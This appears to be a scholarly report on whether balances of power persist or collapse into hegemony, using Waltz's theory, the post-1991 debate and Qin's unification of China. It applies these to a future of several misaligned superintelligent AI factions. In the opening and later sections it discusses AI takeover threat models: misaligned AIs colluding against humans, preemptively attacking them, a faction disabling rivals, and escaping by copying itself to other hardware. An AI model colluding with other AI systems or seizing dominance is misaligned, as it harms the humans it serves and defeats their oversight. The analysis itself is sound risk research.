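# Whether multipolar balances of power persist or consolidate into hegemony

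## What a balance of power is and why the question arises for AI

A balance of power exists when several independent powers compete with no authority above them and none is strong enough to dominate the rest. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether such balances last. In modern Europe, coalitions defeated a succession of powers that sought dominance, from the Habsburgs to Nazi Germany. In ancient China, a similar contest among kingdoms ended in 221 BC with one state, Qin, ruling them all.

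The dispute bears on artificial intelligence because some people hope to play misaligned AI systems off against one another. Suppose people build several AI systems more capable than themselves and fail to align them, so that each pursues goals its makers did not want. The systems' goals would probably also differ from one another. Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, describes, in order to reject it, the plan to put each system in positions where it gains by betraying the others and cooperating with humans, for instance by having one supervise another. At best, the plan would work only while the rivalry lasted. Once one system had beaten or absorbed the others, no rival would be left to compete for humans' help.

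Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, ask how many superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than humans, the future is likely to contain. To explain why the number matters, they suppose that one in ten such systems shares humanity's values. If a single system defeats all the others, there is a ten percent chance that the survivor is friendly. If a large population survives, roughly a tenth of it will be friendly, and humans may also keep some influence by joining coalitions with systems that do not share their values, as small states do among large ones. They also warn that humans could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs, and they only tentatively prefer several superintelligences to one. That preference makes sense only if several systems continue to survive. If five systems survive the early years and one subdues the other four a decade later, humanity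 is back to a ten percent chance that the remaining system is friendly.

A lasting rivalry between AIs is necessary for humans to benefit from playing them against each other, but it would not be enough. Ruthenis compares humans to a tribe that tries this with two colonial powers. The colonizers talk to each other far more often than either talks to the tribe, and they eventually strike a deal at its expense. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) adds that one of two misaligned systems might attack humans first, to get ahead of the other. Human leverage, the ability to gain concessions because rival AIs need or fear human support, could also run out while the rivals are still competing. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) traces this leverage to the AI's dependence on what humans supply and the losses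 humans can impose if bargaining fails. Of these conditions, the history of states is most informative about whether the rivalry would last.

### The vocabulary

In this literature, *anarchy* means the absence of any authority above the competing powers that can enforce agreements or protect them, rather than disorder. When Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, in breach of the treaty that guaranteed Belgian neutrality, Belgium could turn only to the armies of other states for outside help. The competitors are *polities*, meaning any self-governing political units, from city-states such as Venice to empires such as the Ottoman. A *great power* is a polity strong enough to affect the whole system and to resist any other single member. McCallion (2024), in *Grand Strategy*, counts the United States, China and Russia as great powers today, but notes that authors draw the line in different places.

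*Polarity* is the number of great powers in a system. A system with one great power is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar (with exactly three, also tripolar). The Cold War was bipolar, with the United States and the Soviet Union as its two poles. Writers on AI use "multipolar" more loosely. Raemon and Dakara's *Multipolar Scenarios* applies it to any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, including one with only two rivals.

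A polity threatened by a stronger one can *balance*, which means resisting it. It can do this internally, by building up its own strength, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their arms race, or externally, by forming alliances, as Napoleon's enemies did. It can *bandwagon*, joining the stronger or threatening side, as Italy did when it entered the war beside Germany in June 1940, with France already collapsing. Or it can *pass the buck*, leaving others to resist, as the United States largely did until December 1941 while Britain and then the Soviet Union fought Germany. It can also stay neutral, appease the stronger power or submit to it.

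If resistance fails, the winner may stop at *hegemony*, where it dominates others that still exist and keep some autonomy. Hungary after 1945 had its own government and borders, but Soviet troops overthrew that government in 1956 when it announced that it was leaving the Soviet alliance. A *universal empire* absorbs nearly the whole system into one state, as Qin did.

McCallion distinguishes two senses of "balance of power." It can mean any distribution of power, or an equilibrium in which power is spread evenly enough that nobody can dominate. In the first sense, every system always has a balance of power, even one with a single dominant actor. The claim that the balance will persist could turn out false only in the second sense, so this report uses the phrase in that sense from here on.

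### Three quantities that move separately

*Consolidation* is ambiguous too. It can mean a fall in the number of polities, a fall in the number of great powers, or a rise in the largest power's share of total strength. Any one of these can happen without the other two. In an invented system with a total strength of 100, for example, five great powers hold 70 at the start and 200 small polities share the other 30.

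| Stage | Polities | Great powers | Largest power's share of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Start | 205 | 5 | 16% |
| B. The five absorb 180 small polities | 25 | 5 | 21% |
| C. One of the five pulls ahead | 25 | 5 | 41% |
| D. The other four can no longer resist it | 25 | 1 | 70% |

Between A and B, nearly nine in ten polities disappear, but all five great powers survive. Each has absorbed a similar share of the small polities, and the leader is only slightly further ahead. European history looks much like this step, so the shrinking number of European states is poor evidence that rivalry ends in one winner. Between B and D, no polity disappears, but the system goes from a balance to hegemony.

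By the definition above, Stage C still has five great powers, provided that each of the four weaker ones can hold out behind its own defenses, but few people would call the system evenly balanced. Mansfield (1993) argues in *Concentration, Polarity, and the Distribution of Power* that counting poles assumes inequalities among the major powers do not matter, even though many of the leading theories of balancing and war depend on them. Mansfield proposes measuring concentration as well, which reflects both how many major powers there are and how unequal they are.

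A simple version, borrowed from how economists measure market concentration, squares each great power's share of the great powers' combined strength and adds the squares. Five equal powers score 0.20 and a single power scores 1. Stages A and B both score about 0.20 and stage C scores 0.26, so the index shows the change that counting poles misses.

In data on war, the number of major powers and the concentration of capabilities can't substitute for each other. Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found that war was most frequent at intermediate levels of concentration, and that the effect of the number of major powers depended on how unequal they were.

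A share of "strength" is hard to measure. McCallion points out that no single measure of power works across states, that power fades with distance, and that a poor country willing to bear heavy losses can outlast a rich one, as happened to several empires in Afghanistan. Economic output is a common substitute. By that measure, adjusted for price levels, McCallion puts the American share of the world economy at 20 percent at the start of this century and 15 percent in 2024, while China's rose from 8 to 19 percent. The number of states barely changed over the same years.

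### Three positions and where they part

On one view, due mostly to the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, balances of power restore themselves. Powers that want to survive arm and ally against whichever grows too strong, and the more aggressively it acts, the more they resist.

Others hold that competition among powers ends with one winner. A capable contender divides its opponents, defeats them one at a time, and uses what it captures from each to beat the next.

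Another long-standing view is that dominance rises and falls in cycles. One power comes out on top, but the costs of staying there grow while others catch up, until a new leader replaces it or its lead disappears.

*Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) does not fit neatly into one camp. It compares early modern Europe with ancient China and concludes only that universal domination is "no less possible than the balance of power." This contradicts the view that balance is a law, but it does not imply that domination is inevitable.

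Part of the disagreement is about how often balances of power have held. McCallion writes that balancing has so far stopped every aspiring hegemon from founding a universal empire, and cites the Habsburgs, France under the Bourbons and Napoleon, and Germany twice. Those cases are all modern and European. Hui lists classical Greece, the ancient Middle East, ancient China, ancient India and the classical Maya as systems in which domination triumphed, and thinks theorists have mistaken the European experience for the norm. If Hui's list is right, McCallion's claim is true of the world as a whole but false of several regional systems that had little contact with outsiders. Settling this requires a count across many systems, rather than more examples picked by either side. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) set out to provide such a count.

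Resisters may also fail to coordinate. Resistance takes money and lives, and each threatened polity would prefer that another supply them. Hui, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, describes the problem in terms of feedback. When threatened polities balance, a gain by the strongest provokes resistance, which is negative feedback. When they bandwagon or pass the buck, each gain makes the next easier, which is positive feedback. Both patterns occur, so the argument is about which one prevails and under what conditions, including how good the strongest power is at bribing and deceiving its opponents separately.

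The positions also differ on *returns to conquest*, what a conqueror gains from taken territory or resources minus what it uses up in taking and holding them. Those who expect expansion to stall point out that armies weaken as they move away from home and that subject populations resist and need governing. But conquered land also comes with people who can pay taxes and serve in armies. Hui adds that the returns can change, because a state that improves its administration can supply distant campaigns and tax new subjects at a profit where a badly run state would make a loss. If conquest yields a net gain, slow coordination becomes far more dangerous, because a coalition that forms late faces an enemy that has already grown.

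Finally, a lead may widen or shrink without conquest. Under *increasing returns*, a power grows faster the larger it is, which widens the lead. *Diffusion*, the spread of the leader's techniques to its rivals by trade, copying or theft, narrows it. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, with the help of stolen designs.

### From states to AI factions

In the AI version of the question, the competitors are *AI factions*. A faction is an AI system, or a group of copies or allied systems, that pursues shared goals as one actor. Ten thousand copies of a model form one faction if they work toward the same goal, even when they run in different countries for different companies. If some of those copies come to pursue a different goal, they form a separate faction.

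We can therefore infer very little about polarity from the number of AI systems, since one faction can contain any number of them. Millions of systems could all belong to a single faction, leaving humans no rival faction to bargain with. Humans' prospects depend on how many factions could resist any other and how far ahead the strongest is.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top a *singleton*. The term covers both a hegemon that leaves others in existence and an empire that absorbs them. The most discussed route to a singleton is a *decisive strategic advantage*, one large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination.

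Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks a stable plurality is the more likely outcome, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware can expand only so fast, and the leading competitors are close together. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would welcome that outcome but are less confident that it will happen. They argue that the first powerful system would have a motive to disable its rivals early and, tentatively, that it could do so before those rivals had a defense ready.

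Some of the evidence on states may carry over to such factions and some may not, since the two differ in several respects:

- A faction can add members by copying them, as far as its hardware allows, where a state has to raise or conquer its people.
- Developers can modify or retire its members, and so perhaps can the faction itself.
- It can plan, negotiate and act much faster than a government.
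- It has no fixed territory. Copies can move between data centers, although the chips and the power supply do sit somewhere.
- It may be able to prove its intentions by opening its code to inspection, a possibility that Ruthenis discusses.
- Two factions might merge outright, in Ruthenis's account by building a joint successor whose values are a weighted sum of theirs.

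## The view that balances of power restore themselves

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known argument for expecting several powers to survive, in chapter 6 of *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz wrote about states but assumed little about them, and nothing about their territory, their populations or how fast their governments decide. If the argument is sound, it should also apply to other competitors, including AI factions.

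### Waltz's argument

In Waltz's theory, balancing requires only that states live in anarchy and want to survive. Many states will want more than survival, and some may want to rule all the others, but survival is the minimum goal because a state that no longer exists can't pursue any other. The theory still holds if a few states voluntarily give up their independence, as long as others want to keep theirs.

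Under anarchy, each state has to look after its own security, which Waltz calls *self-help*, and states that do it badly suffer. When one power grows much stronger than the rest, the others have reason to fear it even if it behaves well now, since its intentions may change and nobody could enforce its promises. They can balance against it internally or externally. Internal balancing requires no partner, so Waltz expects it to continue even when only two powers remain.

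On this view, states that are free to choose should join the weaker side, because the stronger side endangers them and the weaker side needs them more and will treat them better. Waltz's example is the 1894 alliance between republican France and autocratic Russia, whose governments had little in common except a fear of Germany.

States also copy what works. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other continental powers adopted versions of its general staff, the body of officers that planned its campaigns in advance. Copying reduces the leader's advantage, and states that refuse to copy fall behind.

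Waltz concludes that balances of power form again and again. Any balance may break down, but he expects it to return "in one way or another."

No state has to intend to restore the balance. Waltz borrows the reasoning from economics, where a baker cuts prices to win customers, other bakers do the same, and the town ends up with cheap bread that none of them set out to provide. The bakers don't need to understand the market, because those who happen to make the right choices stay in business and the rest imitate them or close. Similarly, even if every state tried to get ahead of the others, their efforts would tend to cancel out.

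The comparison with firms also exposes a weakness in this view. Some industries end up with a single firm, especially where the largest producer has the lowest costs, and governments pass competition laws partly to prevent this. States have no government above them to do the same. Only resistance by the threatened states can prevent a monopoly of power, so the view depends heavily on how reliably they resist.

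Waltz's theory is compatible with the destruction of individual states and with major war, though critics sometimes suppose otherwise. Austria, Prussia and Russia kept a rough balance among themselves in the late eighteenth century partly by dividing up Poland, which ceased to exist as a state in 1795. Balancing can also require war, as it did when it took two world wars to stop Germany.

Waltz also admits, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), that the theory can't predict when a balance will return, because it describes the pressures on states but not how governments will respond. He adds that a new balance that seems slow to the people living through it will look almost instantaneous in historical perspective. If a balance among AI factions returned after one of them had dominated for fifty years, it would prove Waltz right, but it could come too late to preserve any human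 leverage.

### How often states really balance

The historian Paul Schroeder examined three centuries of European diplomacy in *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994) and found that states mostly did not balance. (Neo-realism, whose leading figure is Waltz, explains the behavior of states mainly by anarchy and the distribution of power.) Some states *hid*, by declaring neutrality or keeping quiet until the danger passed, and many joined the stronger side. Others tried to *transcend* the conflict through law and common institutions. In a crisis over the Holy Roman Empire in 1785, for instance, several of the smallest German states could not stop Austria or Prussia by force, so they appealed to international law and tried to form their own union.

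Elman, Elman and Schroeder (1995), in *History vs. Neo-realism*, debated what these cases prove. The political scientists Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman defended Waltz, and Schroeder briefly replied. The Elmans pointed out that Waltz never expected every state to balance every time. With three or more great powers, he expects some to leave balancing to others and some to let allies draw them into wars, so the confused diplomacy before both world wars roughly fits his theory. They also argued that the states in Schroeder's cases were responding to shifts in power and choosing the best policy within their means, and that small states hid because they were too weak to do anything else.

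Even so, the Elmans conceded the main point. Waltz does think that states in general tend to balance, and the Elmans accepted that Schroeder's evidence of how rarely states do so is a problem for the theory. Schroeder flatly rejected the suggestion that his history, properly understood, supported neo-realism.

Waltz later answered differently, arguing that counting how many states balance and how many bandwagon is irrelevant. He calls drawing conclusions from such counts "the numerical fallacy," because most states are too weak to affect the outcome. His theory requires only that the major states tend to balance when they have to, and that balances keep reappearing.

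This answer works if the question is only whether Europe stayed divided. Dozens of small states accommodated Napoleon, and he still lost. It works less well as a defense of Waltz's explanation, because if few states balanced, something else may have kept Europe divided, such as distance, disease or the conqueror's mistakes. The Elmans reply that Waltz treats the motives of states as assumptions and that a theory should be judged by its predictions, just as economists don't discard their models because some firms fail to maximize profits. That may be enough for explaining Europe, but applying the theory to competitors that have never existed before requires the mechanism to be right, because whatever else kept Europe divided may be missing.

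### States that want more than safety

Randall Schweller objected to Waltz's assumption that states care more about keeping what they have than about acquiring what they lack. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) explains that much of policy depends on whether states oppose a rising power or join it. If states unite against anyone who gains too much, conquest does not benefit the conqueror, and a great power has no need to send troops to defend distant commitments. If they join the winner for a share of the spoils, early gains attract allies and make further gains easier.

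States have often behaved in the second way. Hungary recovered land from Czechoslovakia and Romania with German help between 1938 and 1940, and then joined Germany's alliance. Schroeder's cases, as the Elmans report them, include the Dutch negotiating with France for part of the Spanish Netherlands when they might have resisted France, and smaller powers siding with Peter the Great after his victory over Sweden, mainly to gain part of the Swedish empire. William III of England, whom textbooks often present as the organizer of resistance to Louis XIV, also made a deal with Louis to divide the Spanish inheritance.

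The Elmans were willing to drop the assumption. They argue that a theory in which states can pursue gain as well as safety explains both balancing and bandwagoning, and that it remains neo-realist because states still respond to their external situation and choose the policy that promises a net gain.

If some states seek gain as well as safety, whether a balance restores itself depends on how many strong states are content with what they have. A contender for hegemony with enough spoils to share can win over states that would be expected to resist it. Misaligned AI factions with open-ended goals might resemble Schweller's gain-seeking states more than Waltz's cautious ones.

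### Whether the theory can fail

By the 1990s Waltz's sympathizers had proposed several amendments to his theory. Stephen Walt argued that states balance against threats, which depend on nearness and intentions as well as power. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder explained why states sometimes fail to balance, and Schweller explained why they bandwagon. John Vasquez objected in 1997 that, with all these amendments, no evidence could count against realism, because balancing would confirm Waltz's theory and one of the amendments could explain any failure to balance.

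Vasquez was applying a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Scientists may amend a theory to account for facts that don't fit it, but the amended version should also predict something new that turns out to be true. Lakatos called a research program "degenerating" if its amendments only explain away failures.

Some of the amendments pass this test better than Vasquez allowed. Christensen and Snyder argued that allies who think the attacker has the advantage rush in together, as in 1914, while those who trust their defenses leave the fighting to others, as in the 1930s. Historians could check this claim against other wars and find it false. The Elmans also cite Lakatos's point that contrary facts don't displace a theory until a better one comes along. But Vasquez's charge does hold against anyone who switches between versions depending on the case, so a fair test requires choosing the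 version in advance.

### The problem of acting together

Buck-passing can let a contender win even when every other state wants to stop it. In a hypothetical case, a contender with a strength of 10 faces four states with a strength of 4 each, any three of which can stop it. Independence is worth 8 to each state, and fighting subtracts 3. If the other three fight, a state ends up with 5 by joining them and 8 by staying out. Each state therefore hopes to be the one that stays out, but if two stay out, the other two have a combined strength of only 8 and lose.

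The outcome then depends on how much of a conquered state's strength the conqueror can use. If the contender conquers one of the four and can use all of its strength, it has 14 against the remaining 12, and it is too late to stop it. If it can use only a quarter, it has 11, and the three survivors can still win, but only if all of them fight, so none can safely stay out any longer. Waltz's claim that major states balance "when they have to" describes the second case well, but in the first, states that wait until they have to balance will have waited too long.

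The wars against Napoleon roughly followed the second sequence. Austria stayed out when Prussia fought in 1806, and Russia was nominally on Napoleon's side when Austria fought in 1809. In 1813 all three fought him together, with British money, and won. Whiteneck's *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing* treats the coalitions of 1792 to 1815 as a mix of the two behaviors over different time spans.

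Waltz replies that great powers are few enough for each to see that its own effort matters, and that a state can always arm itself without waiting for partners. But Waltz accepts that weak and divided states may be unable to combine against a hegemon, however much it provokes them, and says this has long been true in the Western Hemisphere. Hui goes further and argues that a skillful contender can deliberately keep its opponents divided.

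### American dominance after 1991

The Soviet Union's dissolution in 1991 left the United States without an equal. Waltz forecast what would follow, so this case is a better test than most of the older ones, whose outcomes everyone already knows.

Waltz called unipolarity the least durable arrangement because dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and because other states worry about a dominant power's future behavior even when it acts with restraint. He expected new great powers to emerge from among China, Japan, the European Union (or a German-led coalition) and, later, Russia. He thought the process would be slow because the Cold War, unlike earlier great wars, had not left several great powers to form a new balance.

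Waltz's forecast about China was a good one. He thought its economy could keep growing at 7 to 9 percent a year for a decade or more, doubling every eight to ten years, and it grew at least that fast. By McCallion's figures, China's share of world output has since overtaken America's. Waltz also warned that expanding the American-led NATO alliance would push Russia toward China, and the two countries have moved closer.

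The other candidates have done less to balance American power. Waltz expected Japan to become less reluctant to acquire nuclear weapons, but it still relies on American protection. The European Union has not become an independent military power. NATO outlived the Soviet Union, whereas the grand coalitions against Napoleon and in both world wars fell apart after victory. Waltz's explanation is that a hegemon can suppress balancing and that Europeans prefer a distant leader to a nearby one. This is plausible, but it also implies that some hegemonies may last.

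William Wohlforth had offered a more general reason in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). When the leader is only slightly ahead, its rivals can hope to catch up by arming or allying. Beyond some point the lead is so large that resistance would require great sacrifice and achieve nothing, so each state accepts the leader's dominance. Geography strengthened the American position because the other major powers are close to one another and an ocean away from the United States. Any of them that armed heavily enough to match the United States would first alarm its neighbors, who would turn to Washington for help. Wohlforth did not expect American dominance to last forever. Waltz describes the disagreement as one about timing, with Wohlforth expecting a balance to return only after a long delay.

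For roughly the first two decades, events seemed to fit Wohlforth's account better. France, Germany and Russia all opposed the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, but they formed no military alliance against the United States. If Wohlforth is right about the threshold, a contender that crosses it quickly enough faces less resistance afterward than it did while rising. Other states had no chance to resist the United States as it rose, because it gained its position in 1991 when the Soviet Union collapsed.

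### Whether the world is still unipolar

Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth still described the world as unipolar in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023). They argued that only China comes anywhere near the United States in overall capabilities, that it remains well behind in technology, and that other states have neither formed alliances nor armed themselves in ways that limit American freedom of action.

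A reply from the Cato Institute disputes all of this, arguing that great powers have never been equals. Historians count Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan as great powers although both were far weaker than the leading state of their day, and the Soviet Union never matched American technology. A great power needs enough equipment of adequate quality, and China, which had almost no computer industry of its own in the late 1980s, now makes many of the world's chips. A country that dominated the world by itself would not need to recruit India and Japan to balance against China, as the United States is doing, and American officials say that they can no longer meet their commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East all at once.

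Much of this disagreement is about definitions. If a great power must be able to affect the whole system and resist any other single member, China qualifies, and the world is no longer unipolar. If it must be roughly the leader's equal, whether China qualifies depends on which measure of power one trusts. Nuclear weapons make the ability to resist a weak test on its own. Russia could have deterred an American invasion in 1995, when few people considered it a pole.

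Neither definition settles whether balancing caused the change. China's military buildup looks like the internal balancing that Waltz predicted. Its economic growth is harder to attribute to balancing, since China had good reason to get rich whether or not it feared the United States, and it did so by trading with the United States and learning from it. The alliances fit Waltz's theory badly, because he expected states to join the weaker side, and Japan and Australia have sided with the stronger power. Walt's amendment easily explains Japan's choice, since China is closer to Japan than the United States is and has territorial disputes with it.

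### What would count against the view

Waltz sets no deadline for balancing, so a long delay alone can't refute his theory. The theory would fail more clearly if several states had the means to match a leader that threatened them but went generations without arming or allying against it. The Western Hemisphere is not such a case, since the states there lacked the means to match the United States. Europe since 1991 comes closer, although most European governments have not regarded the United States as a threat.

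Conquest of a whole system would be stronger evidence against the theory. The theory predicts that states will resist before one of them absorbs the rest, so each such conquest is a failure of the mechanism, even though a defender might say that the theory no longer applies once conquest has ended anarchy. One or two such failures would be compatible with a strong tendency toward balance. But if contenders across many separate systems had subdued their rivals about as often as those rivals stopped them, there would be no such tendency.

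## The view that competition ends in one winner, and how Qin unified China

In 221 BC the state of Qin conquered its last rival, and a system of states that had lasted more than five centuries became a single empire. People who expect competition to end this way usually argue that each conquest makes the next one easier.

### How one victory helps win the next

The argument rests on positive feedback, which is usually compared to a row of dominoes, each knocking over the next. Jervis's *System Effects* (1997) analyzes it alongside the negative feedback behind Waltz's theory.

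A state can gain from a victory even if it captures nothing useful, because the neighbors of the defeated state can no longer count on its army. Schweller notes that would-be conquerors have always expected one success to bring the next. Napoleon said that "only conquest can enable me to hold my position," and in 1811 he expected to be master of the world within five years.

Three years later he had lost his throne. Lazare Carnot, who organized the armies of revolutionary France, had warned in 1794 that annexing territory would weaken the country and lead to an endless war. In a review of *System Effects*, Page points out that governments, unlike dominoes, can see a collapse coming and step in to stop it. Conquest can therefore build on itself only if the remaining states are unable or unwilling to intervene in time.

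### The falling number of polities

If gains compound, the number of independent polities should fall over the long run, and it has. The anthropologist Carneiro, in *From Autonomous Villages to the State* (2005), estimated that the world had about half a million autonomous political units around 1500 BC, most of them single villages, and counted 193 at the time of writing. He called the trend irresistible and thought it pointed to a world state, though that might take hundreds or even thousands of years.

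By these figures, the number halved about every 310 years on average. At that rate it would reach one around 4350. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, get a similar date, around 4600, from an "effective number" of states, which gives large states more weight than small ones. They warn that projections are not predictions and that the number of states has often changed completely within a century.

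Carneiro explains the trend mainly by war in places from which the losers could not escape. In the Amazon, farmland was plentiful, so villagers who lost a war could move away and plant again, and villages stayed independent. On the coast of Peru, desert surrounded the fertile river valleys. Once the valleys filled up, the losers had to stay and submit, and villages merged into chiefdoms and chiefdoms into kingdoms. Similarly, a defeated AI faction could escape by copying itself to hardware outside its enemies' control, but it would be trapped, like the losers in Peru, if its enemies controlled all the suitable hardware.

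The main problem with the extrapolation is that it counts villages and empires alike, so it is weak evidence of whether great powers defeat one another. The count has also risen recently. The United Nations grew from 51 members at its founding in 1945 to 193 now, largely because colonial empires broke up. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* acknowledges this but argues that the trend toward larger polities continues, since the United States is larger than Britain was, and Britain was larger than the Dutch Republic. But a larger leader need not have a larger share of the world's power, because its rivals may have grown too.

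Carneiro also describes how conquerors lose control of the chiefdoms they defeat. The chief of Coosa, a large chiefdom in what is now Georgia, left defeated chieftains in office because it was convenient. When Spaniards visited around 1560, one of them had stopped paying tribute, and Coosa was trying to force him to submit again. Powhatan, who ruled more than 160 villages in Virginia half a century later, avoided this by replacing local chieftains with his own brothers and sons. An AI faction could go further and put copies of itself in charge.

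### Wendt's argument for a world state

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) expects unification much sooner, perhaps within 100 to 200 years. Wendt defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence.

In the first step of the argument, states under anarchy compete to develop better weapons, so war becomes more destructive and a common authority becomes more attractive. Wendt does not think this is enough to create one, because nuclear powers can deter one another and keep their independence, as they did in the Cold War. And even if all states would be safer under a world government, none wants to disarm first.

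Wendt therefore adds a desire for recognition, by which he means that people and groups want others to treat them as having rights. In his account, states begin by recognizing nobody and fighting without limits. They then accept one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars, later give up war among themselves, and later still promise to defend one another. Wendt argues that each arrangement is unstable. Even under mutual defense, a member could leave and rearm, so nobody's rights are secure until a world state can enforce them.

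Wendt also considers conquest, in which one success leads to another until a single state remains. He argues that this world state will be stable if it grants its subjects recognition, but that otherwise they will eventually try to break away. His argument therefore gives little support to the idea that one power will permanently dominate the others. It may also apply poorly to AI, because a winning faction could prevent rebellion by deleting or modifying the systems it defeated.

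Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects to Wendt's claim of inevitability. Wendt is a leading constructivist, one of the scholars who hold that people make international politics what it is through their ideas and choices. Shannon argues that if they are right, very little apart from death is beyond human choice. Wendt allows for choices and setbacks but insists that the system will eventually move forward again. Showing that every earlier stage is unstable does not prove this, because states could alternate between limited war and mutual defense indefinitely, or destroy themselves first.

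### Hui's logic of domination

Neither Carneiro nor Wendt explains how a contender can defeat great powers that are free to unite against it. Hui explains this as a contest between a "logic of balancing" and a "logic of domination."

Under the logic of balancing, threatened states can protect themselves by forming coalitions. They are also protected because expansion takes more resources as it proceeds, until adding another province takes more than it brings in.

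Hui argues that a capable contender can weaken both protections. It can break up coalitions by bribing some members and deceiving others. It can kill large numbers of enemy soldiers so that defeated states do not recover. Most importantly, it can carry out what Hui calls *self-strengthening reforms*, which let it draw soldiers, taxes and competent officials directly from its own population. These reforms raise the returns to conquest and reduce the contender's need for allies, who would want a share of the spoils and might desert.

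Reform and skillful diplomacy can help defenders as well as attackers, and Hui thinks the result depends on who uses them better and sooner.

### From 170 states to seven

The kings of the Zhou dynasty once dominated northern China through subordinate lords. In 771 BC an alliance of frontier peoples captured their capital and killed the king, and the dynasty never recovered its authority. Wilkinson (1999), in *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850*, reports that by 722 BC there were about 170 states in the former Zhou lands. Ten of them stood out and were roughly equal in power.

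For the next few centuries the great powers behaved much as Waltz would expect. Chu, a large southern state, tried to expand northward, and a coalition led by Qi stopped it in 656 BC. The northern state of Jin stopped it again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 but overextended itself, and its neighbor Yue conquered it in 473. Wei was the leading power for part of the fourth century, until its attacks on Zhao and Han led Qi to intervene and defeat it.

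By the middle of the fourth century BC, during the Warring States period, many small states had disappeared and seven major ones remained. Qin lay in the west, Chu in the south, Qi in the east and Yan in the northeast. Between them were Han, Wei and Zhao, which three powerful clans had created by dividing Jin. An observer in 360 BC could reasonably have concluded that the number of states would keep falling but that no one state would conquer the rest. Qin would have seemed an unlikely conqueror, since it had recently lost important territory along the Yellow River to Wei.

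### Shang Yang's reforms

Qin's recovery began in 356 BC with the reforms of Shang Yang, a statesman who had come from Wei. According to Hui, the government granted land to every registered man to encourage farming and taxed away almost everything a household produced beyond its basic needs. By one estimate, the burden was nearly two-thirds of output, though Hui notes that nobody has studied the total systematically.

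Qin also made military service universal and kept an elite professional force. Soldiers who did well received land, honors and servants, while those who deserted or surrendered faced torture or death.

Pines (2024), in *Shang Yang and the Book of Lord Shang*, considers the new system of ranks the boldest change. Qin replaced its aristocratic ranks with ranks of merit, which people could earn by farming and fighting. This gave ambitious commoners a reason to do what the state wanted. Officials drawn from the lower ranks were also more likely than aristocrats to obey the ruler, according to LibreTexts' *Shang Yang's Legalist Policies in Qin*.

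Qin governed through a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages that reached down to individual households. It grouped families into units of five and made members answerable for one another's crimes. Because the government knew who lived where, it could tax and conscript people without relying on local lords.

Pines cautions that some of the reforms probably began before Shang Yang arrived and that many matured only after his death. Hui adds that few of the ideas were new. Other states, especially Wei, had tried versions of them, and Qin applied them more thoroughly.

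Qin began starting wars far more often soon afterward. Hui counts 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BC, of which Qin started 11, or 7 percent. Between 356 and 221 BC it started 51 of 95, or 54 percent, and it won 47 of those 51.

### Why the alliances against Qin failed

From about the 330s BC, diplomats in the other states promoted a "vertical" alliance, which would link the states from north to south against Qin. Qin's diplomats promoted "horizontal" alliances, which linked individual states to Qin from east to west. Coalitions of other states resisted only eight of Qin's 51 offensive wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of these coalitions. The other three won, but not decisively enough to stop Qin's rise.

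The six states kept fighting one another. Of the 95 wars after 356 BC, 27 involved attacks among them, and Qin often invaded during these conflicts. At first it was far from obvious that Qin was the main danger. Qi was the leading power for decades, and Hui thinks Qin caught up with it only around 288 BC. In 284 BC an alliance that included Qin crushed Qi. Qi's defeat removed the strongest obstacle to Qin and made the threat from Qin unmistakable, but by then Han and Wei had lost their best armies.

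Qin was also good at offering separate deals. In 312 BC, when Qi and Chu were allied and each was stronger than Qin, the king of Qin offered Chu 600 *li* of territory to abandon Qi (a *li* is about half a kilometer). Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only six *li*. The king of Chu was furious and attacked twice without proper preparation. He lost badly, and Qi did not help him. In 279 BC Zhao agreed to a peace that left Qin free to invade Chu, and Qin took the western half of Chu's territory.

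Some of Qin's methods worked only because its opponents trusted it. After Qi defeated Wei in 341 BC, Shang Yang led a Qin army against Wei, invited the opposing commander to peace talks and took him prisoner. Qin then seized territory with little fighting.

Bribery could undo even a successful alliance. In 247 BC an alliance under a single general from Wei defeated Qin and drove it back to the Yellow River. Qin paid officials at the Wei court to spread a rumor that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and no later alliance against Qin was effective.

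Waltz would also expect Qin's rivals to copy its reforms. They had tried many, but after a series of defeats they no longer had the means to catch up. Qin made recovery harder by killing captured soldiers as well as taking land. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived through the last decades of the contest, saw no good option for the weaker states, which lost territory piece by piece if they submitted to Qin and exhausted themselves if they kept rescuing their neighbors.

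### Fan Ju, Changping and the final conquests

Around 270 BC Qin sent an army across Han and Wei to attack Qi, far to the east. Fan Ju, an exile from Wei, told the king of Qin that this was a mistake, because Qin could not hold land so far from home. He advised befriending distant states and attacking nearby ones, so that all the land Qin gained would border land it already held. The king later made him chief minister.

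The policy dealt with both obstacles in Hui's theory. Short supply lines reduced the resources Qin needed to expand, and each conquest became a base for the next. Distant states had less reason to join a coalition because Qin was friendly to them and was attacking somebody else. Qi, which mostly kept out of the fighting after its defeat in 284 BC, was the last state to fall.

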